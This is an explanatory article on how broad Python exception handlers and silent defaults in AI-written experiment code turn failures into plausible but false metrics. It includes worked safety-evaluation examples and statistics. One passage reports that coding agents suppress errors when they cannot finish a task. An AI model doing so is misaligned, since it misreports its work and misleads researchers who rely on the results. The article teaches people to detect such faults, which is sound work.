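# Swallowed exceptions and over-defensive error handling in AI-written experiment code

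## Exceptions and experiment pipelines

A swallowed exception is an error that a program catches and hides from whoever uses the result. It is the most damaging product of over-defensive code, which guards against errors that cannot occur or that should stop the program. Human programmers write such code too, but language models tend to write it by habit. In most software, the practice mainly makes faults harder to find. It does more harm in experiment code, where the output is a measurement, because a program that continues after an error can print a number that looks like a finding.

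### What Python does when an operation fails

Much of the code for experiments on language models is in Python. When a Python program attempts something impossible, such as dividing by zero or opening a file that does not exist, Python raises an exception, a signal that interrupts normal execution. Each exception has a type, whose name roughly indicates the problem. The examples in the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* include `ZeroDivisionError`, `NameError` (the program uses a name it never defined) and `TypeError` (the program tries to add a number to text).

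Programs consist largely of functions that call other functions, and the chain of calls still in progress at a given moment is the call stack. An exception travels up this chain. As O'Reilly's *Exception Propagation* describes it, Python first looks for a suitable handler, meaning code that runs when the program catches an exception, in the function where the error occurred. If there is none, that function terminates and the exception passes to the function that called it, where the search begins again. An exception that reaches the top without meeting a handler ends the program. Here is a file, `average.py`, that computes what share of a set of replies is harmful:

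```python
def share(harmful, total):
    return harmful / total

print(share(0, 0))
```

The total is zero, perhaps because an earlier step read an empty file. Python stops and prints a traceback:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "average.py", line 4, in <module>
    print(share(0, 0))
  File "average.py", line 2, in share
    return harmful / total
ZeroDivisionError: division by zero
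```

Real Python's *traceback* defines a traceback as the sequence of function calls that Python prints when an exception goes unhandled. It is easiest to read from the bottom up. The last line gives the exception's type and a short explanation, the lines above it show where the exception was raised, and the lines above those show which call led there.

The program also passes an exit code, a whole number, to whatever started it, usually a command-line shell or a computing cluster's scheduler. Zero means success and any other value means abnormal termination, according to the Python documentation's *sys* page. A script that ends in an unhandled exception exits with code 1, as mathspp's *Setting the exit code* demonstrates with the one-line program `1 / 0`. Unlike the traceback, which is for people, the exit code is mostly for other programs. A script that evaluates a model and then uploads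 the scores can check the evaluation's exit code and skip the upload if it failed.

A programmer who wants the program to continue despite an error puts the risky operation in a `try` block and the handler in an `except` block beneath it:

```python
try:
    result = share(0, 0)
except ZeroDivisionError:
    result = 0.0
print(result)
```

Python runs the `try` block first and skips the `except` block if no exception occurs. If one does, Python abandons the rest of the `try` block and compares the exception's type with the type named after `except`. If they match, it runs the handler and continues after the whole `try` statement; otherwise the exception continues up the call stack. Here the types match, so the program prints 0.0, exits with code 0 and leaves no traceback. Anyone who reads the output will conclude that none of the replies were harmful, when there were no replies.

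The division fails inside `share`, but the handler is outside it. A handler covers all the code its `try` block calls, directly or indirectly, so a single handler near the top of a program can catch errors from thousands of lines of code, including lines its author never read. According to the Python documentation's *Execution model*, a handler can find out what happened and let execution continue at an outer level, but it cannot repair the cause and resume the failed operation, except by running that piece of code again from the top. If the program needs the operation's result, the handler must therefore supply a substitute, try again or let the exception propagate.

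### The stages of an experiment

Most experiments on language models run as a pipeline, in which each stage works on the output of the stage before. Take a team that has fine-tuned a model (trained it further on additional data) and wants to know whether this changed the model's readiness to help with harmful requests. The team puts the same 500 harmful requests to the original model, which serves as the baseline, and to the fine-tuned one. A further language model, the judge, reads each reply and returns a verdict in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data: `{"harmful": true}` or `{"harmful": false}`. The metric, computed separately for each model, is

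share of harmful replies = (replies the judge labels harmful) / 500.

The script first loads the requests from a file. If someone has renamed the column that holds them, the lookup raises a `KeyError`. The script then queries the model over the network, and the provider may reject a query with a rate-limit error if the script has sent too many within a minute. Next, the script extracts the text of the reply from the provider's response. If the provider's filter has blocked the request, the response may contain an empty list instead of a reply, and asking for the list's first item raises an `IndexError`. The script then sends the request and reply to the judge. If the judge puts a sentence of explanation before its JSON, parsing the output raises a `JSONDecodeError` because the text as a whole is not valid JSON. Finally, the script averages the verdicts. An empty string among the true and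 false values makes the addition fail with a `TypeError`, although the original fault occurred earlier in the script.

Other experiments divide the work similarly. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses datasets for loading, solvers for querying and scorers for judging.

Judging is perhaps the easiest of the five stages to get wrong without noticing, because a language model has to produce output that a program can read. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), which used language models to judge the quality of code comments, tracked both verdicts that could not be parsed and verdicts that were valid JSON with empty fields. The empty verdicts are harder to detect because the parser raises no exception. The language of the material and the prompting strategy both strongly affected how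 reliable the judges' output was.

The problem does not arise everywhere. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the judge could also return malformed text. The researchers' code stripped formatting marks, extracted the first JSON object and, if that failed, searched the text for one of the permitted labels. If the search had failed too, the verdict would have counted as a failure with a score of 0.0, but this happened for none of the 72,620 judged outputs. A rule for unreadable verdicts can therefore be harmless, provided that somebody counts how often it applies, as these researchers did.

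The count matters even more when harmful replies are rare. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models, given in response to requests containing an automatically generated attack string. Human labellers found 48 of the replies harmful, or 4.6%. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, although they all agreed on 928 replies and the whole spread came from the other 112. Raising the cutoff on one judge's five-point scale from 3 to the maximum reduced the share from 4.6% to 1.3%. Since working evaluators can differ this much in judgement, a shift of two or three percentage points caused by broken scoring code would hardly seem odd.

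Suppose now that the team asks a coding assistant for the function that obtains the verdict, and receives this:

```python
def is_harmful(request, reply):
    try:
        verdict = ask_judge(request, reply)
        return json.loads(verdict)["harmful"]
    except Exception:
        return False
```

The two lines under `try` are correct. They send the request and the reply to the judge, parse the returned text into a data structure and read its `harmful` field. The problem is in the last two lines, which catch `Exception` and return `False`. `Exception` includes nearly all other exception types, and the Python documentation describes it as a wildcard that catches almost everything. The main exceptions it misses are those meant to stop the program, such as the one Python raises when a user presses Control-C. The code therefore returns `False` whether the cause is a rate-limit error, a malformed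 verdict or a misspelt variable name inside `ask_judge`.

Here `False` is a default value, which the function returns when it fails to obtain a verdict. The function also returns `False` when the judge finds the reply harmless, so the metric counts every missing verdict as a harmless reply. If the file lacks `import json`, which makes the JSON parser available, every call fails and the metric is 0% for both models.

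Published research sometimes adopts a similar rule openly. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) measured how often 79 models comply with harmful requests. It counts both provider blocks and API errors (failures of the connection to the provider's service) as refusals, without consulting its language-model judge. Counting blocks this way is arguably reasonable, because a user of the deployed system would also have received nothing, but after an API error, the model may never have received the request. Because the paper states the rule, readers can question it, whereas the user of `is_harmful` sees only a list of true and false values.

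### Why a crash is useful, and where it is not

Without the `try` block, the first malformed verdict would have stopped the team's run. In research, such a crash is useful because the team learns that it has not yet measured what it set out to measure, the traceback points to the line that needs attention, and the run produces no final percentage that could end up in a paper. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guidance for contributors to a shared collection of evaluations, recommends letting errors crash the program unless there is a clear and justified reason not to, because "failing fast is better than silently running broken code".

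UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes a model's failures, which belong in the metric, from failures in the evaluation setup. Wrong or unusable answers are model failures, while network drops, bugs in the scoring code and the lack of a readable verdict from the judge are setup failures. In the policy's example, four samples produce one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. If the run continues past the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, based on the two samples it could score. Code that scored every failure as a wrong answer would report 1/4, even though the correctness of two of the four samples is unknown. LatticeFlow AI's *Python Scorers*, the documentation of a commercial evaluation product, makes the same point about timeouts, which don't show whether the model was right.

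A program can avoid most of the harm of a crash by saving its completed work before it stops. Otherwise, a run that fails overnight after 480 of 500 requests has to start again, and it is understandable that a programmer would use `except Exception` to prevent that. By default, Inspect stops at the first sample that raises an error, but its log keeps the samples already completed, so a second attempt need not repeat them (UK AISI, *Handling Errors*).

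Catching every exception makes sense in software that people depend on from minute to minute. If an online shop's recommendation system fails, for example, a handler that returns an empty list lets the page load without the panel of recommended products, and customers can still find what they came for and pay. The missing panel misleads nobody, and a slightly poorer page is much better than an error message. The shop still has to choose its default values with care, since a price of zero would do much more harm than an empty panel.

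An experiment's only product is its result, so completing the run gains nothing if that result doesn't come from measurement. Returning `False` after an exception might be sensible in an online shop, where customers are waiting for a page to load. In a scoring function, it invents data, even if neither the programmer nor the coding assistant intended that.

Experiment code can sometimes catch an error without harming the results. A script that fails to delete a temporary file after saving the scores can ignore the failure. If the connection drops for a second and a retry gets a normal reply, most researchers would accept that reply as data. Python uses the same `try` and `except` keywords for these cases as for the scoring function, so the syntax doesn't distinguish harmless uses from harmful ones. When does catching an error corrupt an experiment's result, and what prevents it?

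## Broad handlers and other ways of swallowing an error

A handler swallows an error and corrupts the result when whoever uses the returned value, whether another function or a person reading the final percentage, cannot tell a failure from a real result. The function `is_harmful` swallows errors because it returns `False` both for a harmless reply and for a failure. A handler that saves the completed samples and then raises the exception again does not swallow the error, even if it catches every exception type.

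A simpler rule, such as never catching exceptions, would not suit Python, because working programs raise them routinely. Even a `for` loop ends when its iterator raises `StopIteration`. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) examined the test suites of 25 Python systems and found that, of the 5,372 methods they executed, 21.4% raised exceptions. Among the methods that raised exceptions, the median did so in one call in ten.

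Sometimes the exception even provides the result:

```python
def is_number(text):
    try:
        float(text)
        return True
    except ValueError:
        return False
```

A function that checks whether `text` is a number can try to convert it and return `False` if the conversion fails. *Swallowed Exceptions*, an entry in an online catalogue of defects in model-written Python, treats such functions as legitimate if they catch only the relevant exception type. With `except Exception`, a misspelling of `text` inside the `try` block would make the function return `False` for every input.

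### Borderline cases

The test is harder to apply when the handler leaves some trace of the failure. Suppose a function that scores replies ends like this:

```python
except Exception as error:
    logger.warning("Judge failed: %s", error)
    return 0
```

This handler still swallows the exception, because the code that averages the scores receives only the 0, although someone who reads the log can see that the judge failed. The warning helps if somebody counts the warnings before using the average. If the programmer used `logger.debug` instead, Python doesn't display the message by default, so there is probably nothing to count.

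Returning `None`, Python's value for "nothing", is better. `None` is neither `True` nor `False`, so a scoring function that returns it after an error passes the test. The trouble may come later:

```python
valid = [v for v in verdicts if v is not None]
share = sum(valid) / len(valid)
```

The filter drops the failures, so a reader of `share` cannot tell whether it rests on 500 verdicts or on 50. Printing `len(valid)` beside the share would fix this. A different shortcut, `sum(1 for v in verdicts if v) / 500`, counts every failure as a harmless reply, because Python treats `None` as false in a condition. The test therefore applies at every step between the failure and the number that someone reads, not just in the handler.

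A function that queries the model might instead return the error message:

```python
except Exception as error:
    return f"Error: {error}"
```

The script now sends the error text to the judge as if it were the model's reply. A person would recognise "Error: rate limit exceeded" at once, but the judge will probably label it harmless. Although that label fits the text, it doesn't measure the model's behaviour. Later code could search for the word "Error", but genuine replies may contain it too.

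Python's `find` method can also hide an error. `reply.find("Answer:")` returns the position of that text in the reply, or -1 if the text is absent. But -1 is also a valid index in Python, where it means the last character. If the model leaves out the label, `reply[reply.find("Answer:"):]` returns the reply's last character, often a full stop, and the script scores that as the answer.

Some handlers hide a great deal without swallowing anything:

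```python
except Exception:
    raise RuntimeError("scoring failed") from None
```

Catching an exception and raising a new one with `from None` still stops the run with a non-zero exit code, unless another handler further up catches the new exception, so nobody will mistake the failure for a score. But it makes the failure harder to diagnose. Python normally prints the original exception together with the new one, and `from None` hides the original, although a debugger can still find it in the new exception's `__context__` attribute, according to the Python documentation's *Built-in Exceptions*. Writing `except Exception as error` and raising the new exception with `from error` would keep the cause in the traceback.

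A comment can also make a swallowed exception look like a deliberate decision. In one example from *Swallowed Exceptions*, a function sets up an AI agent's memory system from a configuration file, catches `Exception` and returns `None`, with a comment explaining that memory is optional. Returning `None` is reasonable when the user never asked for memory, but the function also does so when the file is corrupt. The suggested repair first checks whether the file exists, then catches only a few named exception types and logs a warning. This is an improvement because a misspelt attribute now stops the program. By the test used here, however, the repair still swallows the errors it names, because the calling code receives `None` for a corrupt file just as it does for an absent one. An experiment comparing an agent with and without memory could therefore run the agent without memory in both conditions.

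### What a broad handler catches

An `except` clause catches the type it names and all types derived from that type. Python arranges its built-in exceptions in a tree, which the Python documentation sets out in full. These are the branches that matter most for experiments:

```
BaseException
 ├── KeyboardInterrupt         the user presses Control-C
 ├── SystemExit                the program calls sys.exit()
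 └── Exception
      ├── AssertionError       a sanity check fails
      ├── ImportError          a module cannot be loaded
      ├── LookupError
      │    ├── IndexError      a list is too short
      │    └── KeyError        a dictionary lacks the key
      ├── MemoryError          memory runs out
      ├── NameError            a name does not exist
      ├── OSError
      │    ├── ConnectionError
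      │    ├── FileNotFoundError
      │    └── TimeoutError
      ├── RuntimeError
      │    └── NotImplementedError
      ├── TypeError
      └── ValueError
```

Even a fairly specific `except` clause can catch more than it seems to. A programmer who writes `except OSError` with a dropped connection in mind also catches a missing file. `except ValueError` catches the `JSONDecodeError` raised by a malformed verdict, which is a subclass of `ValueError`, but it also catches the error raised by `int("four")`.

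The broadest handler is a bare `except:`, which names no exception type and catches everything under `BaseException`. `except Exception` does not catch `KeyboardInterrupt` or `SystemExit`. Python's designers placed those two outside `Exception` so that code catching `Exception` would not accidentally prevent a program from exiting.

Guidance from OpenSSF, a foundation concerned with the security of open-source software, gives an example of the danger of a bare `except:`, a script that its user cannot stop with Control-C. In a loop over 500 requests, pressing Control-C interrupts only the current request. The handler records `False` for it, which adds a spurious harmless reply to the data, and the loop moves on to the next request.

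A bare `except` catches `SystemExit`, the exception Python raises when code calls `sys.exit`. Suppose `ask_judge` calls `sys.exit("No API key")` when it cannot find the provider's API key. Normally, this prints the message and ends the program with exit code 1. With a bare `except` around the call, the message never appears, every verdict becomes `False`, and the script finishes with exit code 0.

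In *PEP 760*, Galindo Salgado and Cannon (2024) proposed forbidding bare `except:` in Python. They argued that a reader cannot tell whether the programmer meant to catch the terminating exceptions or forgot about them. They accepted that some uses are correct, such as a handler that cancels an unfinished database transaction and re-raises the exception, but thought that such code should name `BaseException` explicitly. They withdrew the proposal in its forum thread because the amount of existing code it would break outweighed the benefit, so the bare form remains legal.

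Replacing a bare `except:` with `except Exception` restores Control-C but leaves most of the problem for experiments, because it still catches the exceptions raised by the programmer's own mistakes. Python looks up a name only when it runs the line containing it. If someone types `verdcit` for `verdict`, the resulting `NameError` is often the only sign of the mistake, and the broad handler hides it. The same handler catches the `KeyError` raised when the judge returns a field named `is_harmful` instead of `harmful`. It also catches `NotImplementedError`, which programmers use to mark a function they have yet to write, so a run can produce a full set of scores even though the scorer is unfinished.

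`except Exception` also catches out-of-memory errors. The Python documentation warns that the interpreter may not always recover completely from a `MemoryError`, so a program that catches one and continues may be in a bad state. When a GPU runs out of memory, PyTorch raises its own error, a kind of `RuntimeError`, which the same handler catches. Long inputs need the most memory, so they are the most likely to end up with a default value.

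The most awkward member of the list is `AssertionError`. Careful programmers protect an experiment with `assert` statements, which raise this exception when a condition is false. Here the protection does nothing:

```python
try:
    scores = load_scores(path)
    assert len(scores) == 500, "some scores are missing"
    mean = sum(scores) / len(scores)
except Exception:
    mean = 0.0
```

If the file contains 480 scores, the assertion fails as intended, but the handler catches the failure and the script continues with a mean of 0.0. Without the `try` block, the assertion would stop the run and show the error. A reviewer who sees the `assert` may well conclude that the script guards against missing scores.

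### Narrow handlers and `finally`

Naming a specific type doesn't guarantee safety. The Daily WTF, a website that collects bad code, published a sample from a developer who relied on a language model. When an object lacks a required field, the code logs an error and then does this:

```python
try:
    raise ValueError("Missing requirement in Test object.")
except ValueError:
    pass
```

Python's `pass` statement does nothing, so the program continues with the defective object even though the handler is about as narrow as it could be. This is a single anecdote, but *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) also describes agents that suppress errors when they cannot complete a task. The paper confirmed 547 safety failures among the bug reports for coding tools.

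Code can discard an exception without any `except` clause at all. A `finally` block contains clean-up work that Python performs whether or not the `try` block succeeded, after which an unhandled exception normally continues up the call stack. A `return` inside the `finally` block cancels the exception:

```python
def score(reply):
    result = 0.0
    try:
        result = ask_judge(reply)
    finally:
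        return result
```

This function returns the judge's score if there is one and 0.0 after any exception, including the one raised by Control-C. Katriel and Coghlan (2024), in *PEP 765*, report a search for `return` and similar statements in the `finally` blocks of the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages. The search found 203 in about 121 million lines. Of these, 149 were clearly wrong, 46 were in tests that used the pattern on purpose, and the other eight seemed correct.

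Katriel reported the faults that were still present to the maintainers of the 73 affected packages. Within two weeks, the maintainers of 40 packages had reacted, and for 35 of these they acknowledged the problem. Two maintainers insisted that their code worked as intended, and one of them seemed unaware of the difference between `Exception` and `BaseException`. Python has issued a warning about the pattern since version 3.14. Its Steering Council confirmed in the forum thread on *PEP 765* that it has no concrete plan to turn the warning into an error.

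### Errors that never reach a handler

Other code avoids raising the exception, so it has no handler for a reviewer to question and less for a linter (a program that scans source code for suspicious patterns) to detect.

The most common example is probably a dictionary lookup with a default. A Python dictionary stores values under keys, and the Python Wiki recommends the `get` method to programmers who would rather have a default value than a `KeyError` when a key is missing:

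```python
harmful = json.loads(verdict).get("harmful", False)
```

If the judge returns `{"is_harmful": true}`, this line yields `False`, and a reply the judge labelled harmful enters the data as harmless. Defaults are fine when a missing key has a definite meaning. In a table of word counts, `counts.get(word, 0)` is correct because a word that never occurred has a count of zero.

`getattr` does the same for an object's attributes, and experiment code often uses it to read settings:

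```python
temperature = getattr(config, "temprature", 1.0)
```

Temperature controls how random a model's replies are. Because of the misspelling, the lookup never finds the setting, and every run uses 1.0. The replies that the results table lists under temperature 0 are real, but the model generated them at 1.0.

pandas, a widely used Python library for tabular data, normally raises an exception when it cannot convert text to a number. One argument changes that:

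```python
scores = pd.to_numeric(table["score"], errors="coerce")
```

Every entry that pandas cannot read becomes NaN ("not a number"), its marker for a missing value. If a judge sometimes writes `4/5` instead of `4`, those scores disappear. NaN is distinguishable from a score, so the conversion passes the test by itself. The next line usually doesn't:

```python
average = scores.mean()
```

By default, pandas leaves missing values out of a mean. For the entries `5`, `4/5`, `2` and `1/5`, the two lines give a mean of 3.5, with no indication that half the scores are missing. Calling `scores.count()` would reveal the loss by returning 2 instead of 4.

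Python also forgives requests for more items than a list contains:

```python
sample = requests[:500]
```

According to the Python documentation, a slice that runs past the end of a list is silently shortened to fit, while asking for a single item past the end raises an `IndexError`. With 480 requests in the file, `sample` contains 480, and a script that later divides by 500 counts the missing 20 as harmless.

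When one program starts another, the exit code replaces the exception as the signal of failure, and the first program has to look at it:

```python
subprocess.run(["python", "evaluate.py"])
```

If `evaluate.py` crashes, this call returns normally. The script may then read the results file left by yesterday's run and report yesterday's scores as today's. Adding `check=True` turns a non-zero exit code into an exception, according to the *subprocess* page of the Python documentation. The developers of egon-data, a research data project, wrote their own version of `run` that always sets it, apparently so they wouldn't have to remember to. The crashed program's traceback normally still appears on the screen, but `capture_output=True` stores it in the returned object instead, so it isn't shown unless someone prints it.

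Shell scripts, which many teams use to chain the stages of an experiment, ignore failures unless told otherwise:

```bash
python evaluate.py > scores.txt; python upload.py scores.txt
```

The shell empties `scores.txt` before it starts the evaluation. If the evaluation crashes, the shell still uploads whatever is in the file, and if the upload succeeds, the script ends with exit code 0. Putting `set -e` at the top makes the shell stop at the first failing command in most cases. However, in `python evaluate.py | tee log.txt`, which displays the output and saves it, the shell uses only the exit code of `tee`, so a crash in the evaluation doesn't stop the script. Adding `set -o pipefail` makes the script stop in this case too.

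### How often human programmers caught everything

Human programmers wrote broad handlers long before language models did. In *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns*, de Pádua and Shang (2017) analysed seven C# and nine Java open-source projects, chosen by their popularity and number of contributors on GitHub. Their tool parsed the source code, traced which exceptions could reach each of nearly 11,800 catch blocks (as handlers are called in both languages), and searched for 19 practices that earlier work considered harmful.

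In the median project, 31.9% of catch blocks caught a generic type such as `Exception`. The median was about 18% for Java projects and roughly 75% for C# projects, and every Java project had a smaller share than every C# project. De Pádua and Shang suggest that the languages' rules may explain the difference. Java's compiler forces programmers to handle or declare certain exceptions, which C# does not require, and popular Java editors propose the specific type.

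A generic catch block may raise the exception again, so it does not always swallow the error. Empty catch blocks were rarer, with a per-project median of about 9%, and about 7% of blocks returned null, the counterpart of Python's `None`. The most common fault on the list, at a median of 40.8%, was a catch block that did not catch all the exceptions its code could raise. Researchers often want this behavior in an experiment, though it may be a fault in a server or an office application.

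The study is useful as history and as evidence that models had plenty of human examples to learn from, but it is a poor guide to model-written experiment code. The projects were established applications and libraries, none of them in Python. Java and C# compilers reject most misspelt names before the program runs, so a generic catch block in those languages hides fewer of the programmer's own mistakes than `except Exception` does in Python.

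## How a default value turns a failure into a result

Simple arithmetic shows how far a default value moves a metric. Suppose a script averages the scores of a set of samples. Let f be the failure rate, the share of samples that produced no real measurement, m the mean score of the samples that the script really scored, and d the score it enters for each failure. For `is_harmful`, d is 0, because Python counts `False` as 0. The script then reports

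observed metric = (1 − f)·m + f·d

The true metric has the same form, except that each failed sample contributes the score it would have received if nothing had gone wrong. If u is the mean of those unknown scores, the true metric is (1 − f)·m + f·u, so the default shifts the result by

error = f·(d − u)

The error is zero if no sample failed, or if the default equals the average of the scores it replaces. Statisticians use the term imputation for filling gaps in data with constructed values, and *Inference with Imputed Data* (Manski, 2022) derives the same condition for imputation in general. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches the true mean only if the constructed values have the same mean as the missing ones.

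*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports that it had no unreadable verdicts, and that counting them as failures, counting them as successes or leaving them out would therefore have given identical results.

### Two conditions with different failure rates

Most experiments compare two conditions, so the error that matters is the error in the difference. With subscript 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the baseline, the script reports

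observed difference = (1 − f₁)·m₁ − (1 − f₀)·m₀ + (f₁ − f₀)·d

If the failure rates are equal, the last term is zero, leaving (1 − f)·(m₁ − m₀). Suppose fine-tuning cuts the share of harmful replies from 20% to 10%, and the judge fails on 30% of both models' replies, whether or not they are harmful. The script reports 14% and 7%. The fine-tuned model still looks safer, but the measured effect is 7 points instead of 10, and in a small experiment the team may dismiss it as noise.

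Faults that affect all conditions alike do fairly little damage to a ranking. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958).

Unequal failure rates are more dangerous than equal ones because they can create a difference between models where none exists. If both models have the same true rate m, failures are independent of harm, and each failure is recorded as the default value d, the observed difference is (f₁ − f₀)·(d − m), where f₀ and f₁ are the models' failure rates. This is zero only if the failure rates are equal or the default equals m.

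In the running example, suppose fine-tuning has made the model's replies longer but no more or less harmful. Each model gives 100 harmful replies to the 500 requests, a rate of 20%. The judge quotes the passages it relies on before giving its verdict, so on long replies it often reaches its output limit before finishing the JSON. It fails on 10 of the baseline's replies (2%) and 150 of the fine-tuned model's (30%). These failures are independent of harm, so they include 2 harmful replies from the baseline and 30 from the fine-tuned model. `is_harmful` returns `False` for every failure, and the script reports 98/500 = 19.6% for the baseline and 70/500 = 14.0% for the fine-tuned model.

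The team now tests whether chance could explain the gap of 5.6 points. The usual test for two proportions pools the results, which gives 168 harmful verdicts in 1,000, and divides the gap by its standard error:

z = 0.056 / √(0.168 × 0.832 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 2.4

By convention, a result is significant if z exceeds 1.96, so the team reports a significant safety gain (p ≈ 0.02) that does not exist. A larger experiment would not help, because a bigger sample reduces random error but not the error from the default. With 5,000 requests and the same failure rates, z would be about 7.5.

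The same failures can also hide a real increase in harmful replies. If fine-tuning had raised the true rate from 20% to 28%, the fine-tuned model would have given 140 harmful replies. The judge would have failed on 42 of them, leaving 98 counted as harmful, the same number as for the baseline. The script would have reported 19.6% for both models.

Failure rates do vary this much in practice, at least between tasks. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on four kinds of judgement and recorded refusals separately from malformed output. One judge, qwen3-8b, returned malformed output on 0.8% of its attempts to judge whether statements were factual and 11.2% of its attempts to choose the better of two responses. Another, claude-sonnet, refused none of the factual judgements and returned malformed output on 0.8%. When it had to decide which of two passages from a collection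 of COVID-19 research better answered a query, it refused 24.7% of the time and returned malformed output another 22.4%. Most of the other judges never refused.

These differences are between tasks, not between two models under test, so they don't show that a gap of 2% versus 30% is common. But the risk is obvious when comparing, for example, one model's replies in two languages, because *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* found that language strongly affected the judges' parse failures.

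### The default sets the direction of the error

With the same failures, the team could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing a different default:

| Score for a missing verdict | Baseline | Fine-tuned | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (`False`, also the majority label) | 19.6% | 14.0% | −5.6 points |
| 0.5 (midpoint) | 20.6% | 29.0% | +8.4 points |
| 1 (`True`) | 21.6% | 44.0% | +22.4 points |

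The true rate is 20% in both columns and the true change is zero.

A default of `False` makes a model look safer in a safety evaluation, because these evaluations usually count bad events. A default of 0 does the same in a test of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can write working malware, because every failure makes the model look less able to do harm. In an ordinary test of ability, a default of 0 makes the model look worse than it is, and a disappointed team will probably look for the bug. Teams have less reason to look for one when the result is good. The study of 79 models counted API errors as refusals, which makes models look safer, while *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* used a cautious default instead.

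Defaulting to the majority label also makes a broken judge look accurate. Suppose people label all 500 of the fine-tuned model's replies, and the judge is right whenever it returns a verdict. It returns 350 correct verdicts, and the default `False` is correct for the 120 harmless replies among the 150 on which the judge failed. The recorded labels therefore match the human labels 94% of the time, although the judge returned no verdict for 30% of the replies.

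On a graded scale, the midpoint is the hardest default to notice. If 10% of a judge's verdicts fail and the rest average 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, a default of 0 lowers the reported mean to 3.6. Anyone who looks at the individual scores may notice the zeros, since the scale has none. A default of 3 gives a mean of 3.9, and each 3 looks like an ordinary verdict. It also narrows the gap between the mean scores of good and bad models.

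Sometimes the code substitutes an answer instead of a score. In a multiple-choice test, a parser that cannot find a letter in the model's reply might default to "A". If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, about a quarter of those defaults are marked correct. A model that cannot follow the answer format then gets credit for questions it never answered.

Researchers tend to catch such errors only when the result is absurd. The first run in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of models that give way when a user disagrees with them, produced 190 verdicts of CORRECT, 10 of RETRACTED and none of INCORRECT. This implied that a model with 1.5 billion parameters had initially answered every trivia question correctly, but the researchers had already read transcripts in which it answered wrongly. Their parser searched each verdict for CORRECT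 first, which also matched INCORRECT. No exception occurred, but the effect was the same as a default of "correct" for every wrong answer. The researchers recommend checking a judge's verdicts for impossible values before trusting them. That check would also catch a missing `import json` that puts both models at 0%, but it would miss an error that produces a plausible score such as 14.0%.

### Crashes scored as wrong answers

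Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a benchmark run that counted setup failures as model failures. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and gave each task a container, an isolated environment with fixed limits on memory and processing power. The cluster killed any container that exceeded its limits, even for a moment. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of cluster errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

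Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six different allowances. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest allowance to 0.5% with no limit, and the model's score rose by 6 percentage points. The drop in crashes does not explain the whole gain. When Anthropic tripled the strictest allowance, errors fell to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance would explain (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed would have produced a wrong answer anyway, so u was close to 0 and a default of 0 did little harm.

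Beyond three times the original memory allowance, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The drop in errors can account for at most 1.6 points of that gain, so most of it came from something else. According to Anthropic, the extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

The case is reassuring only because the tasks were hard. On a benchmark where the model solves 90% of the tasks, random crashes on 6% of them would lower its score by about 5.4 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluations used documented and matched resources. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used the same method to set its allowances, and reports that the remaining errors are mostly refusals by the model and outputs that exceed the token limit, which are arguably the model's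 own failures.

### Leaving the failed samples out

A team that discovers the failures may decide to drop them and average the rest. The script then reports m, and the error becomes f·(m − u). In the running example, the baseline has 98 harmful replies among 490 verdicts and the fine-tuned model has 70 among 350, so both rates are 20%. Dropping the failures reduces precision somewhat but introduces no error here, because the judge failed equally often on harmful and harmless replies.

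The judge's failures may not be independent of harm. A refusal is usually a sentence or two, whereas instructions for carrying out a fraud may run to several pages. If long replies make the judge fail, harmful replies will be overrepresented among the failures. Suppose the fine-tuned model's 150 failures include 60 of its 100 harmful replies. Dropping the failures then gives a harmful rate of 40/350 = 11.4%, against 20% for the baseline, with a z of about 3.3. This spurious safety gain is larger and more statistically significant than the one that `False` produced when failures were independent of harm. Recording these failures as `False` would understate the rate even more, at 40/500 = 8.0%.

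Statisticians have studied this problem for half a century. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps, and the classification that grew out of this work distinguishes three situations:

- Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a failure has nothing to do with the sample, as when a network connection drops at an arbitrary moment.
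- Data are missing at random, a confusing name, if the chance of a failure depends only on things the researcher has recorded, such as the length of the reply.
- Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing score itself, even among samples that are alike in everything recorded.

The distinction matters because a researcher can correct for a cause that is on record. Suppose the fine-tuned model's replies divide as follows, and the judge fails only on long ones:

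| | Replies | Truly harmful | Verdicts obtained | Harmful verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 300 | 20 | 300 | 20 |
| Long | 200 | 80 | 50 | 20 |

The raw average of the verdicts is again 40/350 = 11.4%. But 20 of the 50 long replies with a verdict are harmful, or 40%. If the judge failed on long replies regardless of their content, the same 40% should hold for all 200 long replies. That gives 80 harmful long replies and 20 harmful short ones, or 100 of 500 replies, which is the correct rate of 20%.

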